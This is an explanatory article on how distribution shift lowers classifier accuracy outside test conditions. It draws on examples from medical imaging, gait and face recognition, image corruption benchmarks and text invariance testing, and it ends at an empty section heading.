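# Evaluating learned classifiers on inputs whose conditions differ from training data

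## Why a test score may not hold under other conditions

A learned classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories by a rule fitted to labelled examples. People use classifiers to look for pneumonia in chest X-rays, flag card payments as fraud and judge whether two photographs show the same face. Developers usually test a classifier on examples that resemble its training data. Customers then use it with other cameras, in other hospitals, on other populations or years later, and its accuracy can fall well below the test figure. Machine-learning researchers call this problem distribution shift. Testers of biometric systems, which recognise people by face, fingerprint or voice, have worked on it for decades using different terms.

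### Scores, thresholds and the usual test

Most classifiers compute a score for each input and answer positive if the score is above a threshold, and negative otherwise. Raising the threshold reduces false positives (positive answers where the truth is negative) but increases false negatives (the reverse). The balance between these errors holds only while the distribution of scores stays the same. If night images generally score lower than daytime images, a threshold chosen on daytime images will miss more true cases at night.

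In the usual test, the developer shuffles a pool of labelled examples, holds part of it back, fits the classifier to the rest and measures accuracy on the held-back part. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, assigned 70% of patients to training, 10% to tuning and 20% to testing, and kept each patient within a single set so that no test patient appeared in training. This kind of split can reveal that a classifier has merely memorised its training examples. But it also gives the test set the same make-up as the training set, apart from chance differences, so a larger test set only gives a more precise measure of accuracy on that same mixture of examples.

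A condition is any circumstance under which an input arose, such as the lighting, the camera, the hospital, the language or the date. A stratum is a subset of the test data that shares a condition or a group. If the strata cover the test set without overlapping, overall accuracy is a weighted average:

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

If a test set is divided into strata, overall accuracy is Σ wᵢaᵢ, where wᵢ is the share of images in stratum i and aᵢ is the accuracy within it. For example, a classifier for wildlife camera images might have a test set of 90% daylight images, on which it is 98% accurate, and 10% night images, on which it is 70% accurate. Its overall accuracy is 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 95.2%. At a site where the shares are reversed, it is 0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.70 = 72.8%. The 22.4-point drop comes entirely from the change in shares, since the classifier's accuracy on each kind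 of image is the same at both sites.

### What can change between test and use

Let p be the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y in training, and q the joint distribution in use. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines a shift as any difference between the two, p(x, y) ≠ q(x, y). Narrower definitions specify which part of the joint distribution has changed.

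Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given an input does not, so q(x) ≠ p(x) but q(y | x) = p(y | x). For example, a card issuer might gain many customers who shop online, while any given pattern of purchases remains as likely to be fraud as before. "Covariate" here means the whole input, but testers use the word more narrowly for a recorded variable that describes an input, its source or its condition, such as the camera model or the patient's age.

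Under label shift, the frequencies of the classes change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not: q(y) ≠ p(y), but q(x | y) = p(x | y). In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia classifier trained in August on data where 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August, but more people have it.

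Even if pneumonia causes the same symptoms all year, the probability that a coughing patient has it changes with its prevalence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of pneumonia patients and 10% of other patients cough, and that prevalence is 0.1% in August and 5% in January. The probability that a coughing patient has pneumonia is then 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.0999), or about 0.8%, in August and about 30% in January. A classifier trained on August data will therefore underestimate the probability of pneumonia in patients who cough in January.

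In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes, so q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x). The strict definition also requires q(x) = p(x). *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of patchy ground-glass opacity, a hazy pattern on chest X-rays. Doctors who once labelled some of these patterns as bacterial pneumonia might label them as COVID-19 pneumonia after 2020.

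The cough example does not fit this definition well, because the probability of the label given the input changed there too, although the definition of pneumonia stayed the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues resolve this by defining concept shift according to the direction of causation. Where the input determines the label, as a cardholder's behaviour determines fraud in their example, concept shift is a change in p(y | x) with p(x) fixed. Where the label produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms, concept shift is a change in p(x | y) with p(y) fixed, and a change in prevalence alone counts as label shift. The literature uses these terms more loosely, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one paper that gave two definitions of covariate shift that were not equivalent.

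The categories can also overlap. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that when the input fully determines the label, a label shift also meets the definition of covariate shift. More often, several things change at once, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that neither covariate shift nor label shift alone is enough for common tasks.

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, gives some evidence on how often each kind occurs. They tested models on census and traffic tables from different places or years than the training data, and examined 169 pairs of training and target data in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87.2% of the pairs, a change in the relation between input and label accounted for more than half of the fall. They attribute this to missing columns. Local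 economic conditions, for instance, affect income but do not appear in the census table. They expect the problem to be rarer with images, where annotators label what they can see, so the proportion is a poor guide to photographs.

### A new mix, a missing condition, an outdated label

In the daylight and night example, only the proportion of day and night images changes. If c is the lighting, p(x, y) is the sum over c of p(c) p(x, y | c), and only p(c) differs between the two sites. If every image clearly shows whether it was taken at night, the label probabilities for a given image stay the same, and the change is a covariate shift. This holds even if nocturnal animals become more common overall. Liu and colleagues built a comparable case from Californian income records. They drew 80% of the training data from people aged 25 or under and reversed the proportions in the target data. Accuracy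 fell by 11.2 points, and their method attributed none of the fall to a change in the relation between the records and income.

A tester who knows the accuracy in each stratum can estimate accuracy on a new mix by weighting each stratum by its new share. Importance weighting extends this idea by reweighting the test cases to match the mix expected in use. Both methods assume that night images in use resemble night images in the test, which may not hold if the test images show a floodlit car park and the images in use show a moonless forest.

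No such calculation works for a condition that the data never contained. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates this with a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons. If the test set also contains only photographs, reweighting its results cannot estimate accuracy on cartoons. Suppose a fifth of the inputs in use come from an unseen condition and accuracy on the rest stays at 95.2%. Overall accuracy could then be anything from 76.2% to 96.2%. Without further assumptions, narrowing this range requires collecting and labeling inputs from the unseen condition.

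The correct label for an input can change even when the input resembles the training data. A hospital may have thousands of X-rays with the hazy pattern, all labeled with the older diagnosis. A classifier that reproduces that diagnosis will score as well as before on the old test, even though doctors now consider it wrong. Reweighting the images doesn't correct the outdated labels, so the remedy is to label the images again.

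### Nuisance covariates and shortcuts

A nuisance covariate changes the input but should not change the answer. Darkness, for example, changes the picture of a fox, but the correct answer is still "fox". *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) defines a variable n as a nuisance for the task of predicting y if n affects the data x and is statistically independent of y. Under this definition, a variable can be a nuisance for one task but not for another.

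Age is a nuisance in face recognition, because a person's face changes over the years while their identity does not, but it may be evidence in diagnosis. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) reports that acne patients in its skin-condition data were on average 18.6 years younger than patients with other conditions. A model that ignored age could therefore lose useful information, but one that relied on it too heavily might miss acne in older people.

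Brown and colleagues tested for this directly by training many versions of a model to encode age more or less strongly, then checking whether differences in error rates between ages rose and fell with the encoding. For effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, the link was weak in the original data (a rank correlation of −0.22 between error in predicting age and unfairness). It was much stronger, at −0.67, after they deliberately widened the age gap between patients with and without the condition. For acne they found no significant link, although the models were considerably less sensitive in older patients, so reliance on age was a poor explanation of the acne errors.

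Another difficulty with the formal definition is that the way people collect data can make a nuisance correlate with the label. For example, if one hospital has far more pneumonia patients than another, the marks its X-ray machines leave on the image will predict pneumonia, even though the machines don't cause it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions.

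Zech and colleagues trained a model to detect pneumonia on X-rays pooled from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% were positive, and the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% were. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, for which guessing gives 0.5. The model reached 0.931 on held-back images from the pooled hospitals and 0.815 on images from a hospital network in Indiana. The Indiana set contained only 39 pneumonia images, so the second figure is imprecise, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval, 0.885, is below the pooled result.

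The same model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. The pooled score could exceed both because many of its pairs compare a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who doesn't, and the model can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital, without looking at the X-rays, scored 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital from the image in more than 99.9% of cases. Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each site. Making pneumonia ten times as common at one site as at the other raised the score on the pooled test, but the score in Indiana did not rise to match. A random split could not have exposed the problem, because hospital and disease were just as strongly linked in the held-back images.

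Later medical models show signs of similar behaviour. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined the detection of collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. A classifier that relies on the drain detects patients who have already been diagnosed. They cite an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. For MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text, they measured 0.840 and 0.812. The smaller gap is hard to interpret because three of the five images they inspected by eye contained a drain despite the label "no drain".

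### Mismatch between enrolment and use

An X-ray classifier judges one image at a time, but a biometric system compares two samples, so conditions can cause errors in a second way. The standard vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC (2022). Enrolment means capturing and storing a person's reference sample. A probe is a new sample to be compared with one or more references, and researchers call the set of enrolled references the gallery. A mated comparison pairs two samples from the same person, and a non-mated comparison pairs samples from different people. "Match" now refers only to the system's decision, though it used to also mean that the samples truly came from the same person, according to Biometric Update's *Standard biometrics vocabulary matters, ISO standard update coming*. At a given threshold, the false match rate is the share of non-mated comparisons that the system accepts, and the false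 non-match rate is the share of mated comparisons that it rejects.

A face recognition system's score may drop when someone enrols at noon and returns at midnight, even if the system was trained on plenty of daylight and night images, because the two images being compared were taken under different conditions. A different problem may arise when enrolment and use both rely on infrared cameras but training included no infrared images. The two images then share a condition that is new to the system. Enrolling people again under the conditions of use can remove the first problem without retraining.

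A speech model can represent the same person differently when they switch languages. In *Disentangling Speaker and Language Effects in Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification for Iberian Languages*, Buitrago and Hernando (2026) tested bilingual speakers using a model pretrained on all the languages in their study. The model turns each recording into a vector of length 1. For each speaker, they averaged the vectors in each language and measured the distance between the averages. The distance was 0.425 between Spanish and Galician and 0.785 between Spanish and Portuguese. Speakers of Portuguese also tended to shift in a common direction, which suggests that the shift comes more from the language than from individual habits. The samples were small, with 40 speakers for Portuguese and 21 for Galician. Distance also did not reliably predict lost accuracy, since Catalan and Basque produced similar shifts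 but different patterns of performance.

The time between enrolment and a person's return can also create a mismatch. ISO/IEC calls this reference ageing and notes in its vocabulary that error rates generally increase with the age of the reference. Whether a test captures this depends on how the tester pairs the samples. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) uses each person's most recent photograph as the probe and older ones as the mated references. *From ECG Signals to Representative-Morphology Heatmaps for Biometric Recognition* (2026), on recognition by heart signal, does not require the two samples in a mated pair to come from separate recording sessions, so its error rates may be too low for someone who returns a month after enrolment.

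The setting of a test also limits which effects it can detect, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021) distinguishes three types of evaluation. A technology evaluation runs algorithms on stored samples. The tester controls which probe is compared with which reference and can make very large numbers of comparisons, but nobody is using the sensor during the test, so hurrying or looking away from the camera cannot affect the result. The random split is a test of this type. In a scenario evaluation, volunteers use a complete system in a simulated application, such as a mock border gate, so the sensor and the volunteers' behaviour affect the result. An operational evaluation measures a system in its actual setting with the population it serves, where the tester has less control over lighting, behaviour and who turns up. For example, a sensor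 may be unable to read someone's fingerprint. False match and false non-match rates count only completed comparisons, so they exclude that person, and a test on stored fingerprints may never have included them. A scenario evaluation can record the failed capture.

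## Experiments that change one condition at a time

When a classifier does worse at a second hospital, the cause may be the X-ray machine, the patients, the labels or a mixture of these. A tester can separate these causes by changing one condition, keeping the others the same and comparing the results. Some testers capture new samples under planned conditions, for example by asking the same people to walk past a camera with and without a briefcase. Others alter stored images or sentences, which costs less but only works for changes that software can imitate.

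### The HumanID Gait Challenge

Gait recognition identifies people by how they walk. In 2002, many gait algorithms had perfect scores on the datasets then available, which were mostly small, indoor or limited to a few conditions. Several of these algorithms did worse than a simple baseline on the first release of the HumanID Gait Challenge, a set of outdoor recordings with planned changes in conditions.

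*The HumanID Gait Challenge Problem* (Sarkar, Phillips and colleagues, 2005) describes the full data set, which the researchers filmed at the University of South Florida in May and November 2001. The 122 volunteers walked around two ellipses about 15 metres long, one on grass and one on concrete, while two cameras filmed each course from directions about 30 degrees apart. Most people walked both with and without a 6 kg briefcase, and a little over half also walked in a second pair of shoes. The data cover five conditions with two values each: surface, camera view, shoes, briefcase and date. Filming all 122 people in all 32 combinations would have produced 3,904 sequences, but the researchers obtained 1,870. Only 33 people came on both dates.

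All 12 experiments use the same gallery, which holds one sequence of each person walking on grass in the first pair of shoes, without the briefcase, filmed by the right-hand camera. Each of the 12 probe sets differs from the gallery in one or more covariates. For each probe, the algorithm ranks the gallery by similarity, and the identification rate is the share of probes for which the right person comes first. Random guessing would give a rate of 0.8%. The baseline algorithm extracts the walker's silhouette from each frame, scales it to a standard height and measures how much the silhouettes in two sequences overlap.

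The baseline identified 78% of probes in the easiest experiment, where only the shoes changed. When only the surface changed, it identified 32%. The lowest rate was 3%, or one of 33 probes, when the sequences being compared were filmed six months apart.

The table below lists the experiments, with the results that *Covariate conscious approach for Gait recognition based upon Zernike moment invariants* (Aggarwal and Vishwakarma, 2016) reports for two later methods. The gait energy image averages a person's silhouettes over a walking cycle. Aggarwal and Vishwakarma's method also discards parts of the body whose shape differs unusually from the gallery, for example because of a bag.

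| Probe set | Changed from the gallery | Probes | Gait energy image | Aggarwal and Vishwakarma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | View | 122 | 90% | 97% |
| B | Shoes | 54 | 91% | 96% |
| C | View, shoes | 54 | 81% | 93% |
| D | Surface | 121 | 56% | 68% |
| E | Surface, shoes | 60 | 64% | 64% |
| F | Surface, view | 121 | 25% | 34% |
| G | Surface, shoes, view | 60 | 36% | 37% |
| H | Briefcase | 120 | 64% | 96% |
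| I | Briefcase, shoes | 60 | 60% | 92% |
| J | Briefcase, view | 120 | 60% | 86% |
| K | Date, shoes, clothes | 33 | 6% | 27% |
| L | Surface, date, shoes, clothes | 33 | 15% | 24% |

With the gait energy image, accuracy is 56% on probe set D, which changes the surface, and 64% on probe set E, which changes the shoes as well. E contains only about half as many people as D, so the two rates describe different groups, and the higher rate may not be due to the shoes.

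Sarkar and colleagues found that changing shoes reduced the identification rate least, followed by changes in view, briefcase, surface and date. They repeated the experiments with eight different galleries, and the order of difficulty hardly changed. However, a probe can fail because it looks less like the person's own reference or because it looks more like someone else's. To isolate the first effect, they measured how much each covariate changed the similarity between two sequences of the same person. The median change was 0.84% for shoes, 1.56% for view, 2.73% for briefcase, 4.25% for date and 6.55% for surface. Surface had a larger effect than date on this measure, but the difference was not statistically significant.

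Each of the two largest effects has more than one cause. People returned in November in different clothes and often different shoes, and the light had changed too, so the 3% does not measure how much a person's walk changes in six months. In the surface comparison, the researchers used one camera model on the concrete course and another on the grass, and shadows spoiled more silhouettes on concrete, so some of the loss may come from the filming. But the length of people's walking cycle also varied more between surfaces than between views or shoes, which suggests that the surface affects the walk itself.

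The experiments also lack a control in which people walk a second time under the gallery conditions, so nobody can tell how much of the 22% error rate in the easiest experiment is due to the change of shoes.

### Factorial designs and interactions

A full factorial design tests every combination of the chosen conditions. Each combination is a cell, and adding a two-valued condition doubles the number of cells because the tester has to run every existing cell at both values. With k such conditions there are 2ᵏ cells, so five conditions give 32 cells and ten give 1,024. In recognition systems, the gallery and the probe each have their own conditions, so five two-valued conditions give 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairings.

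With k conditions, changing one at a time takes only k + 1 cells, or six for five conditions. However, this design measures each effect only while the other conditions stay at their reference values, so it misses interactions, where the effect of one condition depends on the value of another.

Probe sets B, C, E and G in the table show an interaction between view and surface. All four involve a change of shoes, and together they cover both views on both surfaces. With Aggarwal and Vishwakarma's method, changing the view lowers identification from 96% to 93% on grass but from 64% to 37% on concrete:

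interaction = (37 − 64) − (93 − 96) = −24 percentage points

A tester who changed the view only on grass would conclude that a 30-degree change hardly matters. Each person counts for almost 2 points in these small probe sets, so the figure of 24 is rough. The larger sets A, D and F show the same pattern.

When testing every cell is impractical, a tester can run a fractional factorial design, which uses a balanced subset of the cells. Sixteen of the 32 cells are enough to estimate the separate effects of five conditions, if the tester chooses them so that every pair of values occurs equally often. The standard 16-cell design cannot distinguish the effect of each condition from the interaction of the other four, but testers usually assume that this interaction is small. If volunteers miss sessions and leave the cells unevenly filled, as in the HumanID data, regression on the covariates can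 recover some of the lost information.

### Gait tests with more conditions

Sarkar and colleagues chose their five covariates from a longer list and left clothing and walking speed uncontrolled. Zou, Fan and colleagues tested both and many more in *Cross-Covariate Gait Recognition* (2023). They filmed 970 people in a warehouse with 33 cameras. Each person walked 54 times over about two hours. The dataset, CCGR, has 53 walking conditions, of which 21 are single and 32 are mixtures, such as a coat with an umbrella.

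The best existing model, DeepGaitV2, identified 82% of people on an earlier outdoor dataset but only 42.5% on CCGR when both gallery and probe could come from any condition. Zou and colleagues raised the CCGR figure to 52.7% by giving the same model images with the body parts marked. Both versions often failed to match people across conditions, even though they had trained on other people filmed under the same 53 conditions.

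Unlike HumanID, CCGR includes a second normal walk as a control. With a gallery of normal walks, DeepGaitV2 identified 82.3% of people on that second walk, 75.4% when they carried a bag, 60.5% under an umbrella and 53.5% in a thick coat. The coat lowered accuracy more than any carried object. Accuracy fell to 32.6% when several people walked together and hid parts of each other's bodies. The model also identified 45.0% of people who were standing still, so it must use body shape as well as movement.

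The mixtures show how losses combine. A coat lowers accuracy by 28.8 points from the 82.3% measured on the second normal walk, and an umbrella lowers it by 21.8. If the losses added up, accuracy with both would be 31.7%. If each condition removed a fixed proportion of correct identifications, it would be 82.3 × (53.5 / 82.3) × (60.5 / 82.3) = 39.3%, and the measured figure is 37.8%. For a coat, umbrella, bag and fast walk together, adding the losses predicts 3.2%, multiplying the proportions predicts 26.6%, and DeepGaitV2 scored 27.6%. So whether conditions appear to interact depends on whether the tester counts points or proportions. The proportional rule is not reliable for every mixture. For people standing still with a coat, bag and trolley case, it predicts 23.8%, but the model scored 18.4%.

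Even this dataset covers few of the possible mixtures. Its single conditions, excluding normal walking, could form 190 pairs, though some are physically impossible. Zou and colleagues filmed 11 of them, choosing mixtures that are common in daily life. That choice is sensible for estimating everyday accuracy, but it does not give a balanced design for separating the effects of each condition.

Accuracy drops further on recordings from outside the training dataset. For *GaitFace*, Komaty, Luevano and colleagues (2026) filmed 70 people outdoors at distances of up to 100 metres, in two sessions several weeks apart. They tested models trained on other datasets, matching every probe from the second session against a gallery of normal walks from the first. From the ground-floor camera, DeepGaitV2 identified 28.7% of people walking normally, 26.6% simulating a phone call, 25.0% carrying a bag and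 23.8% wearing a different jacket. BiggerGait, a 2025 model that uses colour images, identified 3.2% on normal walks.

The jacket lowered DeepGaitV2's identification accuracy by about 5 points, but more than 70% of its identifications had already failed on normal walks. Distance, the gap between sessions, unfamiliar data and a ground-floor camera that the researchers had moved could all have contributed to those failures. Komaty and colleagues also compared probe and gallery only across different walking directions. Because the test had no normal probes from the first session, it can't be used to determine how much each factor contributed.

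### Reference and target conditions

ISO/IEC 21472, *Scenario evaluation methodology for user interaction influence in biometric system performance* (2021), gives a procedure for making such comparisons in scenario evaluations. The tester specifies a reference evaluation condition, which reflects the established set-up, and at least one target evaluation condition, which includes something new. The evaluations must be identical except for the factors under study. In one of the standard's examples, the sensor is 1.20 metres high in the reference condition and 1 metre or 1.50 metres high in the target conditions. In another, the sensor is clean in the reference condition and dirty in the target condition.

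The result is a difference between error rates. If the false non-match rate is 2% with the clean sensor and 5% with the dirty one, dirt adds 3 percentage points for that system and those volunteers. The tester also has to specify the enrolment conditions, since a mismatch between enrolment and use can itself add errors.

A target condition may change several factors together. Testing a sensor that is both lower and tilted is reasonable if a customer plans to install it that way, but the result won't show whether height or tilt caused the extra errors. ISO/IEC also allows factors that are characteristics of the users, such as physical features or experience with the device. A tester can give half the volunteers practice, but can't change their age or height. Comparing tall and short volunteers therefore may not isolate the effect of height, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

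Under the standard, evaluators choose which factors to test. If they compare sensor heights but don't test wet hands, the results won't show how wet hands affect performance.

### ObjectNet

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) applied controlled capture to general object recognition in *ObjectNet*. They paid workers to photograph household objects in the workers' own homes, and gave each worker random instructions for which room to use as the background, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. A chair might lie on its side on a bathroom floor, which is rare in web photographs. The test set has 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet, the collection of web photographs used to train most image classifiers at the time.

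On the shared classes, those classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. Because the instructions were random, a researcher can compare upright and overturned chairs within ObjectNet and attribute the difference to rotation. The drop from ImageNet to ObjectNet is harder to interpret because the homes, cameras and framing also differ. Ali Borji's reanalysis, *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (2021), found that accuracy rose substantially when the classifiers were given only the object instead of the whole scene. Some of the drop therefore came from clutter and framing, which the instructions did not control.

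Later models did much better. In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million images paired with text, reached 72.3%, while an older classifier with the same accuracy on ImageNet scored 32.6%. Google's CoCa reached 82.7% in 2022. These models were trained on far larger and more varied collections of images, which probably included more unusual angles and backgrounds.

### Images altered by computer

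Photographing the same object in clear weather and fog takes patience. Software can add fog to a stored photograph in a fraction of a second, and the original photograph then serves as an exact control. Hendrycks and Dietterich used this approach in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) to create ImageNet-C. They applied 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images:

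- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five severities, so every photograph has 75 altered versions. Let E(s, c) be a classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s. Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

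CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [E_AlexNet(1, c) + … + E_AlexNet(5, c)]

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions, multiplied by 100. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier from 2015, scored 76.7.

A classifier can lower its mCE by making fewer errors on all images, including clear ones. A second measure therefore subtracts each classifier's error rate on clear images from its error rates on corrupted images before dividing. ResNet-50 scored 105 on this relative measure. It made fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption raised its error rate slightly more than AlexNet's. mCE is more useful for choosing a classifier for foggy roads, while the relative measure is more useful for judging whether newer classifiers have become less sensitive to corruption.

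Because the software's edit is the only change to each image, the difference in accuracy is the effect of that edit, which may not be the effect of real fog. ImageNet-C lays a fog pattern over the whole picture, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar et al., 2022) used estimates of depth to make such effects follow the shape of the scene. Even then, the camera's exposure and the drivers' behaviour stay as they were on a clear day. Separate evidence is needed to show whether scores on altered images predict scores on newly collected photographs.

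A classifier can also score well on a corruption because it was trained on that corruption. Geirhos and colleagues reported in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) that networks trained on one type of noise could beat humans on it and still fail on another type that people see as similar. An average score over 15 corruptions is therefore a poor guide to performance on a corruption outside that set.

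The same concern led Li, Klein and colleagues to introduce LAION-C in 2025. Modern models learn from huge web collections that already contain blurred and heavily compressed pictures, so ImageNet-C no longer tests them on anything new. LAION-C uses six artificial distortions that are rare on the web, including stickers pasted over the object and pictures rebuilt as mosaics. Many current models found the distortions difficult, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers on the same tests. Choosing distortions for their novelty made the benchmark less realistic. Few applications involve classifying mosaics, and a good score on them is little evidence of how well a model will perform in fog.

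### Invariance tests for text

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) developed a similar method for text in *Beyond Accuracy*, which introduced a testing tool called CheckList. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not affect the answer and counts how often it does. For a classifier that judges whether a message is positive or negative, the steps are:

1. Take a set of messages, such as complaints and thanks sent to airlines.
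2. Replace a detail that should not matter, for example changing "Chicago" to "Dallas".
3. Run the classifier on the original and altered messages.
4. Divide the number of messages whose classification changed by the number tested. This is the failure rate.

When Ribeiro and colleagues changed place names, Google's commercial sentiment classifier failed the invariance test on 20.8% of the messages. The test needs no labels because it only compares the classifier's answers with each other. It therefore cannot show that any answer is right, and a classifier that classifies every message as positive would pass every invariance test.

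CheckList therefore includes two other kinds of test. A directional test makes a change that should push the answer one way. For example, adding an insult to a message should not make the classification more positive. A minimum functionality test uses short sentences with known answers. Google's classifier failed 76.4% of one such test, made up of sentences with negations. These results are for systems sold in 2020. They count failures among sentences the testers wrote, so they do not estimate how often the same problem occurs in customers' messages.

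The main risk is that an alteration changes the input's meaning. "The flight to Dallas was cold" and "The flight to Chicago was cold" express the same complaint, but replacing a peaceful city with one at war could reasonably change how readers interpret a message. The tester has to check such cases by hand before counting them as failures.

### Generated counterfactual images

Swapping a place name is easy, but nobody can photograph the same person on the same day with a different skin tone or at another age. Image generators can approximate such a photograph by producing a counterfactual image, which estimates how the original would have looked if a single attribute had been different.

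Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tested gender classifiers this way in *Towards Causal Benchmarking of Bias in Face Analysis Algorithms*. They used a generator that turns a list of numbers into a picture of a face. They first produced many faces and asked people to rate attributes such as skin tone, hair length and age. They then worked out how to adjust the numbers to change one attribute while keeping the others roughly constant, and generated sets of matched faces. They asked people to rate these new faces too, and compared the classifiers' errors across the ratings. The second round of ratings matters because changing one attribute, such as skin tone, may also change another, such as hair length.

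This method and the usual analysis of ordinary photographs gave different explanations of the classifiers' errors. Errors appeared to depend on gender and skin colour in the photographs, but on gender, hair length, age and facial hair in the matched faces. If darker-skinned women in a photograph collection more often have short hair, a classifier that mistakes short-haired women for men will do worse on them, even if it ignores skin colour. The experiment therefore helps explain what causes the errors, while the photographs show which people in the collection experience them.

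Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, apply the idea to chest X-rays and the detection of pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs. Their generator follows a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, where sex, age, race, lung size and effusion all influence the image. For each X-ray, the procedure is:

1. Infer the remaining details that make this patient's image unique.
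2. Set sex and age to new values, keeping those details and the other variables fixed.
3. Generate the new image. With two sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90, each patient gets 16 versions.
4. Run the classifier on all 16 and compare its answers.

Let g(x̃ᵢₘ) be the predicted probability of effusion for version m of patient i, and let N be the number of patients. The average prediction for a patient is p̄ᵢ = (1/16) Σₘ g(x̃ᵢₘ). Ibrahim and colleagues then calculate several measures, including:

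- **Counterfactual marginal risk:** (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(p̄ᵢ, yᵢ), the loss of the averaged prediction, where yᵢ is the true label and ℓ is a penalty for wrong probabilities.
- **Interventional expected risk:** (1/N) Σᵢ (1/16) Σₘ ℓ(g(x̃ᵢₘ), yᵢ), the average of the separate losses.
- **Flip rate:** the share of versions whose answer at a fixed threshold differs from the answer for the original image.

The loss of the averaged prediction can differ considerably from the average of the separate losses. Suppose a patient has effusion and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.9 for the male versions and 0.1 for the female ones. The averaged prediction is 0.5, with a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.69. The separate losses are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. The second measure exposes the disagreement better because averaging the predictions first hides part of it. Other measures use only the worst versions for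 each patient or the variance of the predictions.

To check the measures, Ibrahim and colleagues built biased classifiers. For some, they removed most men with effusion and most healthy women from the training data, so that sex predicted effusion. They increased the bias in nine steps and counted how often each measure rose. Averaged over three runs, the ordinary loss on the original images rose in 6.33 of the nine steps, and the interventional expected risk rose in 8.66. For one type of bias, the ordinary loss barely changed, from 0.444 without the bias to 0.443 with it, while the interventional risk rose from 0.594 to 0.771.

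The measures can thus rank classifiers by a known bias, but their absolute values are harder to trust. In a test on X-rays from a second dataset, the flip rate was 14.3% for the classifier without added bias, 15.8% for the one with the strongest sex bias, and 17.4% for the one with the strongest age bias. The added bias therefore does not explain most of the flips. The flip rate alone cannot show whether they occur because the ordinary classifier relies on age and sex or because the generated images have flaws, such as a faint smudge where fluid would appear.

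The causal graph also determines which features change when the patient's sex is changed. In this method, the female version of a man's X-ray keeps his lung size. A generator that let lung size vary with sex would produce a different image and might produce a different flip rate. Ibrahim and colleagues advise testers to validate the generator and also test on real external data. Radiologists could check the generator by looking for fluid in the altered images without knowing which version they are seeing.

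## Test sets collected from other places, times and sources

To measure how a classifier performs at a hospital where the scanners, staff and patients all differ from those in the training data, a tester needs data from such a hospital. Software can add fog to a photograph, but it cannot reproduce such a hospital. Results on data collected there include the effects of differences that nobody recorded.

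### Holding out whole groups

A random split puts cases from every hospital into both training and test data. A grouped split keeps each hospital's cases together:

1. Choose the unit that will be new in use, such as the hospital, camera, country or year.
2. Assign every unit to the training, validation or test set, so that no unit appears in two of them.
3. Fit the classifier on the training units and choose its settings on the validation units.
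4. Measure accuracy on the test units and, for comparison, on held-back cases from the training units.

The right unit for splitting data into training and test sets depends on how people will use the classifier. A hospital that trains a classifier for its own future patients should split by patient, while a company that sells its classifier to hospitals that didn't supply the training data should split by hospital.

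The number of places, times or sources in a test set matters as well as the number of cases. Camelyon17 contains lymph-node images from five hospitals, in which a classifier has to detect tumour tissue. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports that a network trained on images from three of the hospitals was 96.6% accurate on held-back images from those three, but 78.7% and 67.3% accurate on images from the other two. Each hospital supplied tens of thousands of test images, so the random choice of images explains little of the 11-point difference between the two new hospitals. Two hospitals are still too few to predict accuracy at another hospital.

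### Random splits of neighbouring cases

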